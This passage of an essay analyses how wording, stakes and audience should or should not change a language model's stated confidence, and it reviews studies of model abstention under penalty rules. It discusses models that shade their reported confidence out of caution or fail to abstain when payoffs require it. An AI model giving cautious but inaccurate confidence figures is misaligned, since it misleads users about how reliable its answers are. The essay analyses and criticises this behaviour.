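People respond to the source of the words, but not quite in the way the table sets out. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants, using options framed, for example, as a 90% chance of winning or a 10% chance of losing. In some conditions the speaker had less freedom to choose the frame, which resembles the coin. In others the speaker was a competitor instead of a collaborator, which is closer to the salesman. Competition consistently reduced the framing effect,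 but limiting the speaker's choice did so only occasionally, mostly when the same people saw both frames. So people seem to consider whether they can trust a speaker more readily than whether the speaker had any choice, although a pure leakage account predicts that both matter.

The same test works for questions put to a language model. A user who asks "When did the Simplon Tunnel open?" instead of "Since which year has it been open?" presumably chose the wording for style, which has nothing to do with the date. The ratio is therefore 1, and a model that is 80% confident in 1906 should stay at 80%. "Did the tunnel open in 1906?" is different, because people who name a year often have a reason for it. If users would name 1906 with probability 0.3 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, the model's odds should rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. If a program fills in the year at random,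 the model should stay at 80%.

Bayes' theorem also shows how strong the evidence must be to justify a given shift in confidence. For a rewording to justify a drop from 80% to 60%, users would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to choose that wording when the model's answer is wrong as when it is right, which is hard to believe for most paraphrases.

### What leakage does not explain

People's responses to the disease problem, where "200 people saved" is reworded as "400 dead", are harder to defend in this way. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established leakage for risky choices like this one. Even if speakers choose their frames for a reason, that reason must also justify how listeners respond. Both programmes are described in the same frame, so "saved" would have to convey information that favours the certain programme over the gamble, and it isn't obvious what that could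 be.

An experiment that Sher and McKenzie call preliminary provides slight evidence that people's wording reflects their preferences. Participants read full descriptions of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then wrote up the options for a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described the certain programme by the lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But nearly everyone described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 people will be saved and a chance that 600 will die. The experiment is therefore little evidence of what people convey when they frame both programmes as gains or both as losses, as the original problem does.

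McKenzie and colleagues have a different defence for such cases, which works even if the frames leak nothing. Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are *complete*: of any two options, a person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference is fragile, since adding a dollar to either side breaks the tie. So a person with complete preferences almost always has one best option, and anyone who switches between two uninformative frames must have chosen worse at least once. (The disease problem may be an exception, since someone who cares only about averages can pick either programme.)

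McKenzie and colleagues see no good argument that preferences have to be complete. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which the hat and the money are worth the same to them. This person has no preference between the hat and $15, and still has none if the offer rises to $16. If they take the hat when the choice is described one way and the money when it is described another way, the difference is arbitrary, but neither choice is worse than the other. The same thing happens when someone weighs two qualities with only a rough idea of their relative importance.

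Preferences can also have gaps because values conflict. Sartre's example is a student who feels a duty to fight the Nazis and a duty to stay with his mother, but has no rule for ranking the two.

McKenzie and colleagues admit that this argument has a limit. Two arbitrary choices that are harmless separately can do harm together, as in Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such combinations are common outside laboratories.

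### Do people want to be consistent?

Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who see that their answers conflict don't want them to depend on the wording. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this was an anecdote, without data. Frisch asked people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the wording whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% agreed, and in another 47% did.

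McKenzie and colleagues describe three newer experiments from a paper they were still preparing. In one, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that it leaves 20% sick, and participants also saw the results in a pie chart. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's phrasing influence her. Reading an argument for invariance, an argument about leakage, or both made no significant difference.

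In another study, people rated how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once when it was described as "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of them. When the experimenters put the descriptions side by side, 15% of participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to give different ratings, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had shown a framing effect gave an average of 6.4, and the others gave 3.3.

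The disease problem produced a similar split, although the researchers analysed only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. About a fifth of these switched programmes between frames. The switchers rated the reasonableness of responding differently to the two frames at 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the rest rated it at 0.1. Hearing arguments for and against invariance again had almost no effect.

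So Kahneman and Tversky were wrong to suppose that nearly everyone wants to be consistent. How many people want to be consistent doesn't settle whether they should be. The beef experiment is the most relevant here because it concerns a question of fact. A shopper who sees only "15% fat" has some reason to suspect that the beef is fattier than usual, but a participant who has seen both labels and knows they describe the same beef no longer does. Rating the beef differently under each label then makes sense only if the participant is still imagining two separate sellers.

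### Agamemnon's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez takes a bolder view in *Frame It Again* (2020) and *Rational Framing Effects* (2022). He thinks someone can know that two descriptions pick out the same act and still rationally prefer it under only one of them. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the king of Greek legend, who has to sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers obeying Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to killing his daughter. Yet he knows that obeying Artemis and killing his daughter are the same act.

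Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical because he takes them to be about acts under a description. If they were about the acts themselves, they would form an ordinary cycle. In his view, a rational person facing a choice like this considers it under each description in turn and compares what stands out under each.

His critics mostly agree that Agamemnon is torn. *Rational Framing Effects* appeared with 27 commentaries. One of them, *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), objects that Agamemnon knows he is looking at one outcome, so he has no basis for confining each preference to one description of it. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, suggests that Agamemnon would rather obey a goddess, and would rather not kill his daughter, only when other things are equal. Those two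 preferences don't form a cycle. Lau adds that if someone does care about the description itself, we can treat it as part of what that person is choosing, and extensionality still holds. Zultan (2022) similarly sees an ordinary trade-off between aspects of one outcome.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, are more sympathetic. They think Agamemnon-like cases are better understood as gaps in a person's preferences than as cycles. The person accepts two ways of valuing the options and has no principle that reconciles them. This seems the best available reading, because it keeps Bermúdez's plausible idea that each description brings out something real without requiring anyone to rank an act above itself. It doesn't provide a method for reconciling the two valuations, and Sher and McKenzie say that nobody has a good theory of that yet.

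### From preferences to probabilities

The idea of leakage applies to probabilities without modification because it was already about them. The patient views the treatment more favorably because she has become more confident that it is better than the standard one.

The wording of a hypothesis can even change how strongly the same observation supports it. McKenzie and Mikkelsen told people that everyone has genotype A or B and personality type X or Y. Some participants tested "if someone has personality Y, they have genotype B", and others tested "if someone has genotype A, they have personality X". These hypotheses are logically equivalent, yet in each group most people thought the person with the traits mentioned in the hypothesis supported it most strongly. Sher and McKenzie defend this judgment because people usually phrase hypotheses in terms of rare traits, and a coincidence of rare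 traits is better evidence. For someone testing whether dwarfism causes extra fingers, a person with dwarfism and eleven fingers is much stronger evidence than one of the many people with neither. When the experimenters used real conditions and reminded participants which were rare, the effect of the wording almost disappeared.

The argument from incomplete preferences carries over only partly to confidence. The nearest parallel to an incomplete preference is an *imprecise credence*, a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a model's evidence about the tunnel supports anything from 60% to 80% for 1906, and nothing more exact. Then 65% under one wording and 75% under another are both consistent with the evidence.

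But a credence, unlike a taste for hats, can be scored against a fact. Replacing both reports with their average would lower the mean Brier loss, whatever the date was. The range also allows only shifts that stay inside it, so a drop from 75% to 40% would still be an error. Even within the range, there is no reason to report 65% for one wording and 75% for the other. A model could follow a fixed rule, such as always reporting the middle of the range, and give 70% both times, or, better, it could report the range itself.

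An agent can also protect itself from the trader by using the range as the gap between its buying and selling prices. If it pays at most $0.60 for a $1 ticket on 1906 and sells one for no less than $0.80, the trader can't profit by buying tickets from it and selling them back.

Bermúdez's case for framing effects does not apply to a factual question such as when a tunnel opened. Agamemnon has two conflicting values, but no such values bear on the tunnel's date. The evidence may conflict, as when a guidebook gives 1906 and a plaque gives 1905. But both sources belong to E, which stays the same however the question is worded, so a change of wording is no reason to switch from believing one to believing the other. Bermúdez's advice to look at a question from more than one side still applies, since a second description may bring to mind a consideration that the first did not.

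### A criterion for legitimate sensitivity

These arguments suggest a criterion for *legitimate sensitivity*, a shift in stated confidence that is justified because the change of context bears on whether the answer is true. The criterion is a synthesis, and none of the authors above proposes it in this form. A change of context may move confidence if it does at least one of these things:

- **It changes the proposition.** The crews digging the Simplon Tunnel broke through in 1905, and trains began running in 1906. "When was the tunnel finished?" could be about either date, so it may deserve a different confidence from "When did it open?" Some psychologists defend answers to the disease problem on similar grounds. Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", though McKenzie and colleagues find this reading implausible for gambles about money.
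- **It supplies evidence.** The evidence may be in what the new words state or in the fact that someone chose them. The conditional-independence test decides whether there is any, and the ratio in Bayes' theorem limits how far confidence may move. A shift in the right direction can still be too large.
- **It prompts further reasoning that bears on the answer.** The conditional-independence test assumes that the listener has already worked out everything that E supports, which no person or model has. The longer list of diagnoses may have helped the Stanford doctors in this way.

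An imprecise credence is not on the list. It can make a small shift tolerable, but it cannot justify one.

Further reasoning is the easiest of these excuses to abuse, because almost any change in a prompt might have led to a useful thought. If it did, that thought should be equally valid under the old wording. Suppose a model's confidence drops from 80% to 60% after a rephrased question leads it to consider that the tunnel has two possible dates. If the user returns to the original phrasing in the same conversation, the model's confidence should stay at 60% unless that phrasing settles which date the user means. If it returns to 80% without a new reason, considering the two dates probably didn't cause the drop.

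## Should higher stakes change confidence, or only what is done with it?

A mason about to carve the opening date of the Simplon Tunnel asks a model for the year. A right answer saves the mason $300 of research, and a wrong one costs $2,700, the price of a new stone. If the model declines to answer, the mason neither gains nor loses. The model's credence in 1906 is 0.8. The price of the stone matters to whether the model should name a year, but philosophers disagree about whether it should also change the 0.8.

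### The answer threshold

Count the gain from a right answer as 1, the loss from a wrong one as λ, and the payoff from abstaining as 0. For the mason, λ is 2,700/300, or 9. If the credence in the answer is *c*, the expected payoff from answering is

c − (1 − c)λ = c(1 + λ) − λ.

This is above zero when

c > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the *answer threshold*, the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining.

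| Loss if wrong (λ) | Answer threshold | Expected payoff from answering with a credence of 0.8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.8 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 | answer |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | either |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | abstain |
| 99 | 99% | −19.0 | abstain |

So the model should give 1906 to someone doing a pub quiz, where λ might be 1, but refer the mason to the archives. Its credence *c* is 0.8 in both cases. The stakes affect the decision by changing the threshold, and nothing in the calculation requires them to change *c* as well.

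### Why a cautious number can do harm

Higher stakes are also no reason to lower the number that the model reports. The expected Brier loss is lowest when the report equals the model's credence, and multiplying the loss by a number *k* to reflect the stakes doesn't change that. With a credence of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.16*k* for reporting 0.8 and 0.17*k* for reporting 0.7. Raising *k* from 1 to 1,000 increases the difference from 0.01 to 10, so high stakes are a reason to estimate the number more carefully.

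This depends on multiplying the whole loss. Suppose a developer wants to discourage overconfidence and triples the loss only when the answer is wrong. The best report is then

p/(p + 3(1 − p)),

which is 0.57 for a credence of 0.8. A model trained under this rule would learn to say 57% when it is right 80% of the time. Someone who knew the formula could convert the number back, but most users would take the 57% at face value.

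A user with a λ of 3 has a threshold of 75%. If the model reports 80%, the user acts on the answer and gains 0.2 points on average. If the model lowers its report to 70% out of caution, the user calculates an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, and ignores an answer that was worth using. Over 100 such questions, the user would have gained 80 points from right answers and lost 60 from wrong ones, so the caution loses the user 20 points. The penalty for a mistake is counted twice, once when the model lowers its report and again when the user compares that report with the threshold.

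Reporting 80% confidence as 70% leads to the wrong decision for every user with a λ between about 2.3 and 4. It doesn't help anyone else, because users with a lower λ, such as 1, act either way, and those with a higher λ, such as 9, abstain either way.

It also isn't always clear whether a higher or lower probability is more cautious. If a doctor asks how likely it is that a patient has a bacterial infection, an estimate that is too low may leave the infection untreated, and one that is too high may lead to needless antibiotics. The doctor can usually weigh those harms better than the model can, but needs a probability that the model hasn't already adjusted for them.

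### The bank on Saturday

Some philosophers think stakes affect more than how a person should act. *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment* (Schroeder, 2017) gives two versions of a well-known example. Hannah and her wife Sarah drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit their pay and see long queues inside. Hannah remembers the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, so she says they can come back tomorrow. In one version, they have no bills to pay. In the other, their mortgage payment is due on Sunday, their account is nearly empty and they are about to lose their house.

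Hannah's memory is equally good in both versions. Yet many people feel that her belief that the bank will be open is rational only when little depends on it. If they are right, practical matters can affect what someone knows, or may rationally believe, without being evidence about it. Philosophers call this *pragmatic encroachment*.

In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) describe a case in which Hannah has told Sarah that the almond butter sandwich is on the right of the fridge and the peanut butter one is on the left. Sarah happily gives the right-hand sandwich to a friend who has no allergies. When her nephew visits, she gives him tuna instead, because peanuts could kill him. It seems natural to say that Sarah knew which sandwich was which when she served her friend, but doesn't know it when she serves her nephew. One principle that would explain this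 is that you don't know something if you could not rationally act as if it were true.

None of this shows that Sarah or Hannah should have a different *credence*. Suppose Hannah is 90% sure that the bank will be open. Queueing is a loss of 1 for her, and coming back to find the bank closed is a loss of 2 in the relaxed version and 100 in the desperate one. Leaving therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 in the relaxed version and 10 in the desperate one, so she should go home in the relaxed version and queue in the desperate one, even though she is 90% sure in both.

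Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, explains how Hannah's belief could change while her credence doesn't. On this account, you believe something if taking it for granted would make no difference to what you prefer among the options that matter. The relaxed Hannah prefers to go home, and would still prefer it if she took for granted that the bank will be open. The desperate Hannah prefers to queue, but would go home if she took it for granted, so her 90% credence doesn't amount to belief. Weatherson holds that people with the same evidence are justified in having the same degree of belief, and that the stakes affect only whether that degree counts as believing.

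Ross and Schroeder also think evidence should determine credence, but they treat belief as an automatic tendency to rely on something in reasoning, rather than as a high enough credence. People need such tendencies because they can't weigh every possibility. Someone choosing between two trains assumes that the fares haven't changed and that nobody will rob them on the way. The tendency has to stop when a mistake would be disastrous, which is why Sarah stops relying on what Hannah told her.

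Schroeder argues that people would be exploitable if their credences changed with the stakes. Suppose Hannah's credence that the bank will be open on Saturday is 0.8 on Friday afternoon, and rises to 0.9 once the bank has shut and she no longer has a decision to make. On Friday afternoon she would pay $0.20 for a ticket that pays $1 if the bank is closed on Saturday. That evening she would pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is open. She would have spent $1.10 to get back $1, without learning anything about the bank in between. She also doesn't need a lower credence to act cautiously, because if losing the house is bad enough, even a 10% chance of it makes queueing the better choice.

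### The case for letting credence respond

Gao (2022), in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, disagrees. In Gao's example, someone buying sandwiches for a friend has tasted a sample and noticed no peanuts. The buyer's credence that the sandwich is free of peanuts is 0.8 if the friend merely dislikes them, 0.7 if the friend has a serious allergy, and 0.9 if the friend has no allergy and the buyer is in a hurry. Gao reads the psychological evidence as showing that people's confidence roughly follows this pattern, with high stakes moving it towards 0.5 and haste moving it towards 0 or 1.

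Gao accepts that this falls short of ideal rationality and that a clever trader could exploit it, but such traders are rare, and Gao thinks people are better off with the habit than without it. The drop to 0.7 makes the buyer check the label, and the rise to 0.9 saves time when little is at stake. To resist these influences, people would have to notice each one, though they are often barely conscious of it, and then correct for it. Since people are bad at reasoning with probabilities, their corrections might make them less accurate. Gao responds similarly to the suggestion that people should keep their credences fixed and use decision theory to handle the stakes, arguing that formal decision theory takes too much effort for everyday use.

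This is a good defence of a human habit, but it doesn't apply well to a model's stated confidence. Comparing 0.8 with λ/(1 + λ) takes a computer almost no effort. More importantly, Gao's buyer uses the credence only for one decision of their own, whose stakes they know, while a model reports its confidence to other people, who have their own stakes. Moving confidence towards 0.5 is also cautious only when an answer is more likely right than wrong. If a model's best guess at an obscure date has a 20% chance of being right, moving the number towards 0.5 makes the guess look more reliable than it is.

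The debate does leave room for one kind of change. If Weatherson or Ross and Schroeder are right, a model could tell a quiz player "I know it was 1906" and tell the mason "I don't know for certain, so look it up", and be right both times. It should still say 80% to both when they ask for a probability. (The severity of an outcome can also affect what people take words such as "unlikely" to mean, which is another reason to give the number.)

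### How stakes can matter indirectly

High stakes can justify more checking. Suppose that looking up the date always reveals whether 1906 is right, but subtracts 0.3 from the value of the result. With a λ of 1, answering at once is worth 0.6. Checking first, and answering only if the date is right, is worth 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, so the model should answer without checking. With a λ of 9, the model's best option without checking is to abstain, which is worth 0. Checking is still worth 0.5, so the model should now check.

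The result of the check is then a good reason to change the credence, but the prospect of checking is not. There is an 80% chance that the check will raise the credence to 1 and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 0, so the expected credence after checking is still 0.8. A model that gives 60% because it ought to look the date up is treating the need for more evidence as evidence against its answer.

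If a warning only prompts further thought, any change in confidence that results should also hold for a user who never mentioned a mason.

Stakes can also be evidence that a question is hard. People may be more likely to add "please be careful, a mistake would be expensive" when they have already seen conflicting dates. Suppose users add such a warning to 20% of the questions the model would get right and 30% of those it would get wrong. The warning then multiplies the model's odds of being right by 0.2/0.3, from 4:1 to about 2.7:1, so its credence should drop from 80% to 73%. A bet can also be evidence, since a stranger who bets a fortune that 1906 is wrong may have seen the plaque. Gao cites several philosophers who argue that being offered a bet with an extremely large potential loss changes a person's evidence.

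If the warnings are unrelated to difficulty, the odds stay at 4:1. Experimenters can ensure they are unrelated by using the same set of questions with every penalty.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that tests of language models should do something similar. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which makes λ zero, so a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. They suggest adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. That penalty is the answer threshold worked backwards. A *t* of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a *t* of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty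 of 2 for a *t* of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty for a wrong answer to the harm it does, but that harm varies with the user and the task. Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, even an arbitrary one, at least makes the test fair, because a single model can then be best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, which model scores best depends on how readily each one answers and how large the penalty is.

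Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. This leads to the same decisions, since answering earns *c* on average, which is more than *t* whenever *c* > *t*. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), four frontier models tested under this rule abstained more as *t* rose, but at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

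*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence and abstention together, using a test called RiskEval. The researchers told ten models from 2025 that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong answer would lose λ points, and replying "ABSTAIN" would score 0. They varied λ between 0.1 and 100 and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions across many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths).

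The models' average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Wang and colleagues rightly call this desirable, because the penalty has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. A small drop would still have been reasonable, since a model might suspect that an examiner who deducts 100 points has set hard questions. But the models also hardly changed how often they abstained, which was a serious mistake. When the penalty λ is 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%. The models still answered nearly every question on Humanity's Last Exam, when they should have declined almost all of them. Adding an instruction to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

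The flat confidence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that doesn't respond to the penalty at all would also report the same confidence throughout. Averages can also hide opposite changes on individual questions, although large hidden changes are less likely because the models' calibration and discrimination stayed about the same too. A model that abstained more as the penalty rose, but still reported the same confidence in each answer, would be better evidence.

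Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if a simple rule had decided for them, answering only when their stated confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). The table covers Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. Scores are average points divided by 1 + λ, and a model that always abstained would get 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied |
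|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models improved, by between 0.31 and 0.69, so their stated confidence contained information that they had not used in their decisions. But all of them still scored below zero, because the rule relies on stated confidence and these models gave many wrong answers with more than 91% confidence, enough to pass the threshold at a λ of 10. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were much better calibrated, the rule raised GPT-5-nano's average score across all penalties from 0.16 to 0.26, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.37 to 0.39.

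According to Moon, an earlier study by Wu and colleagues found that frontier models did refuse more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for wrong answers grew, but not as many as the payoffs warranted. The models did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. This suggests models can do each step but often fail to combine them.

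### Pleas, praise and criticism

Users more often convey stakes with a remark than with a scoring rule. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) made such prompts popular by adding phrases like "This is very important to my career". The most effective phrase differed between its two sets of tasks. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) found very small effects on accuracy. Human-written encouragement raised it by about 2.2%, and angry messages lowered it by about 0.1%. Neither study tested threats or promises of payment.

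If a plea makes a model more accurate, the model's confidence should rise to match, but on these figures by no more than a couple of points. A larger change would need another justification. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put approval, criticism or irrelevant text in front of questions for open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. These additions, even the criticism, raised stated confidence without bringing it any closer to token confidence. Praise and criticism are not stakes, but the result shows how easily a remark unrelated to the answer can change the confidence a model reports.

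### Does confidence drive abstention at all?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence does affect their decisions, although RiskEval might suggest otherwise. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and measured token confidence. Then they asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

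GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty or subject matter. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and each extra 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. The models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers controlled for token confidence.

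The prompt in this experiment changed more than the stakes. Along with the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry, it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options. A model that believed this had a reason to lower its credence, so the 57% doesn't measure the effect of caution alone.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% when shifted towards low confidence, and 7.0% when shifted towards high confidence.

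The effect is large, but confidence in the answer may not have produced it. The researchers picked the confident questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of *abstaining*. The difference they added may therefore have directly changed how likely the model was to abstain. In a follow-up analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift by the same gap, which is almost the same thing as the decision whether to abstain. The finding that confidence predicts abstention does not have this problem, because the researchers measured that confidence in a round where the model could not abstain.

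Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but followed the instruction only roughly. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold up to 80%, but at a threshold of about 46% it was already as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma 3 barely adjusted to the threshold until the researchers had tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and picked one that worked.

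They conclude that the threshold changed the models' decision rule and left their confidence essentially unchanged. This is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The confidence scores in the analysis came from the earlier round, which had no threshold, so the threshold could not have affected them. As with Smolin and Wilder's bets, a uniform drop in confidence would have produced the same results.

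### Naming abstention works better than pricing it

A model that abstains more after a warning about penalties may be responding to the penalty, or just to the suggestion that it can abstain. To separate these effects, Moon gave 500 short factual questions to each of twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered under the later scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with and without an extra line telling it to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

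| Average abstention | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

That last figure partly reflects a ceiling, since models that already decline 93% of questions can't decline many more. A small increase would even be rational for a model that thought nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. But abstention also didn't rise without the line, when it had plenty of room to. And in four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

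Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed credence could explain. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9. Without the extra line, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model did so on 40%. Moon points out that the stated threshold may have changed the models' credences, which would be the error this section is about. Random variation in their decisions could also explain some of the reversals.

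To test whether the models lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy, Moon supplied one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the same problem came without a question or answer, so the presence of a real question seems to have made it harder for them to apply the rule. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better with a supplied probability, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, their abstention rose by only about 3 points as the threshold rose.

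Zong and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, kept the model fixed and varied the payoffs in the prompt. According to Moon, they found that a reward for abstaining influenced decisions far more than a penalty for mistakes did. Part of this is rational. If abstaining earns *a*, the answer threshold becomes

(λ + a)/(1 + λ).

Starting from a penalty λ of 1 and no reward for abstaining, raising the reward *a* by 0.5 lifts the threshold from 50% to 75%, while raising λ by 0.5 lifts it only to 60%. Under this formula, a sensible model would respond more to the reward but would still respond to the penalty. Moon interprets the data as showing that models respond more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns.

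Moon's models are small, and those in RiskEval are from 2025. Similar tests on the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, so the exact percentages may no longer apply to the systems most people use. But in any such test, a high rate of abstention does not show that a model is weighing the stakes.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If models can't apply a threshold reliably, a program can do it for them, as in Wang and colleagues' calculation. Moon tried a version that first corrects the confidence scores. The program prompts the model to judge whether its answer is right, takes the probability of "yes", and adjusts it using questions with known answers. It passes the answer on only if the adjusted probability is above *t*.

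Unlike the unaided models, this system answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 46% at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Under the scoring rule, it beat the models with the "I abstain" line by 0.067 points per question at 0.5. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both scored within 0.01 points of the score for always abstaining.

The adjustment can also fail on new kinds of questions. When Moon fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining. When the collections were swapped, the program was too cautious but still beat the models at 0.5. Without any adjustment, the raw scores also did worse than always abstaining at 0.75. An external threshold therefore guarantees fewer answers when the stakes are higher, but it guarantees a better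 outcome only if the confidence scores are accurate for the questions at hand.

The alternative is to train the model to decide for itself whether to answer. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. Training with four thresholds instead of two made the answer rate fall as the threshold rose, as it should, but asking for a brief reply still raised the rate.

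*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses rewards to teach a model to answer or abstain according to the confidence target in the prompt. An earlier method with the same aim produced models that behaved much the same at every target. Rewarding the decision, rather than a cautious number, allows the penalty for a wrong answer to be as large as the user's stakes require without giving the model an incentive to report 57% when its confidence is 80%.

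## May confidence be fitted to the audience?

Listeners differ in what they understand as well as in what they stand to lose. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that a course of tablets will clear a man's infection within a week. A statistician, the man himself and his young daughter each ask how likely that is. The doctor can reasonably answer each of them differently, but all three answers should convey the same probability, because who is asking doesn't affect whether the tablets will work.

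| Listener | Reply | What the listener can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | "0.70, based on 200 similar patients" | 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.03 |
| Patient | "About 7 in 10 people like you are better within a week" | about 70% |
| Daughter | "If ten dads took these tablets, about seven would be better by next week" | about 7 in 10 |
| Daughter | "They'll probably work" | anything from just over half to nearly certain |
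| Daughter | "They'll make Daddy better" | 100% |

One way to test a reply is to ask the listener how many out of ten such patients will recover. A listener who heard any of the first three replies should say about seven. One who heard "They'll probably work" might also say seven, but one who heard the promise won't.

The doctor has changed the precision, the vocabulary and how much she says about the evidence. She could also decline to give the daughter a forecast ("Let's see how he is next week"), which conveys no false probability. An adult who notices her avoiding the question may still draw conclusions from that.

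The Brier score gives a rough idea of how much precision the doctor can drop. If her probability is *p* and the listener ends up with *r*, the expected loss rises by (*r* − *p*)². Rounding to the nearest 10% adds at most 0.0025. A "probably" that the listener hears as 90% adds 0.04, and the promise adds 0.09. Rounding also errs in both directions, so it doesn't make the doctor systematically too sure or too doubtful.

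Extra decimals can even do harm. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much, even from a model that is well calibrated on average. But too little precision wastes information. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times, and a plain vote among its answers was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by the model's confidence raised accuracy to 75.3% when the model chose from three phrases, and to 78.3% when it gave a score from 0 to 10.

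### How people read "likely"

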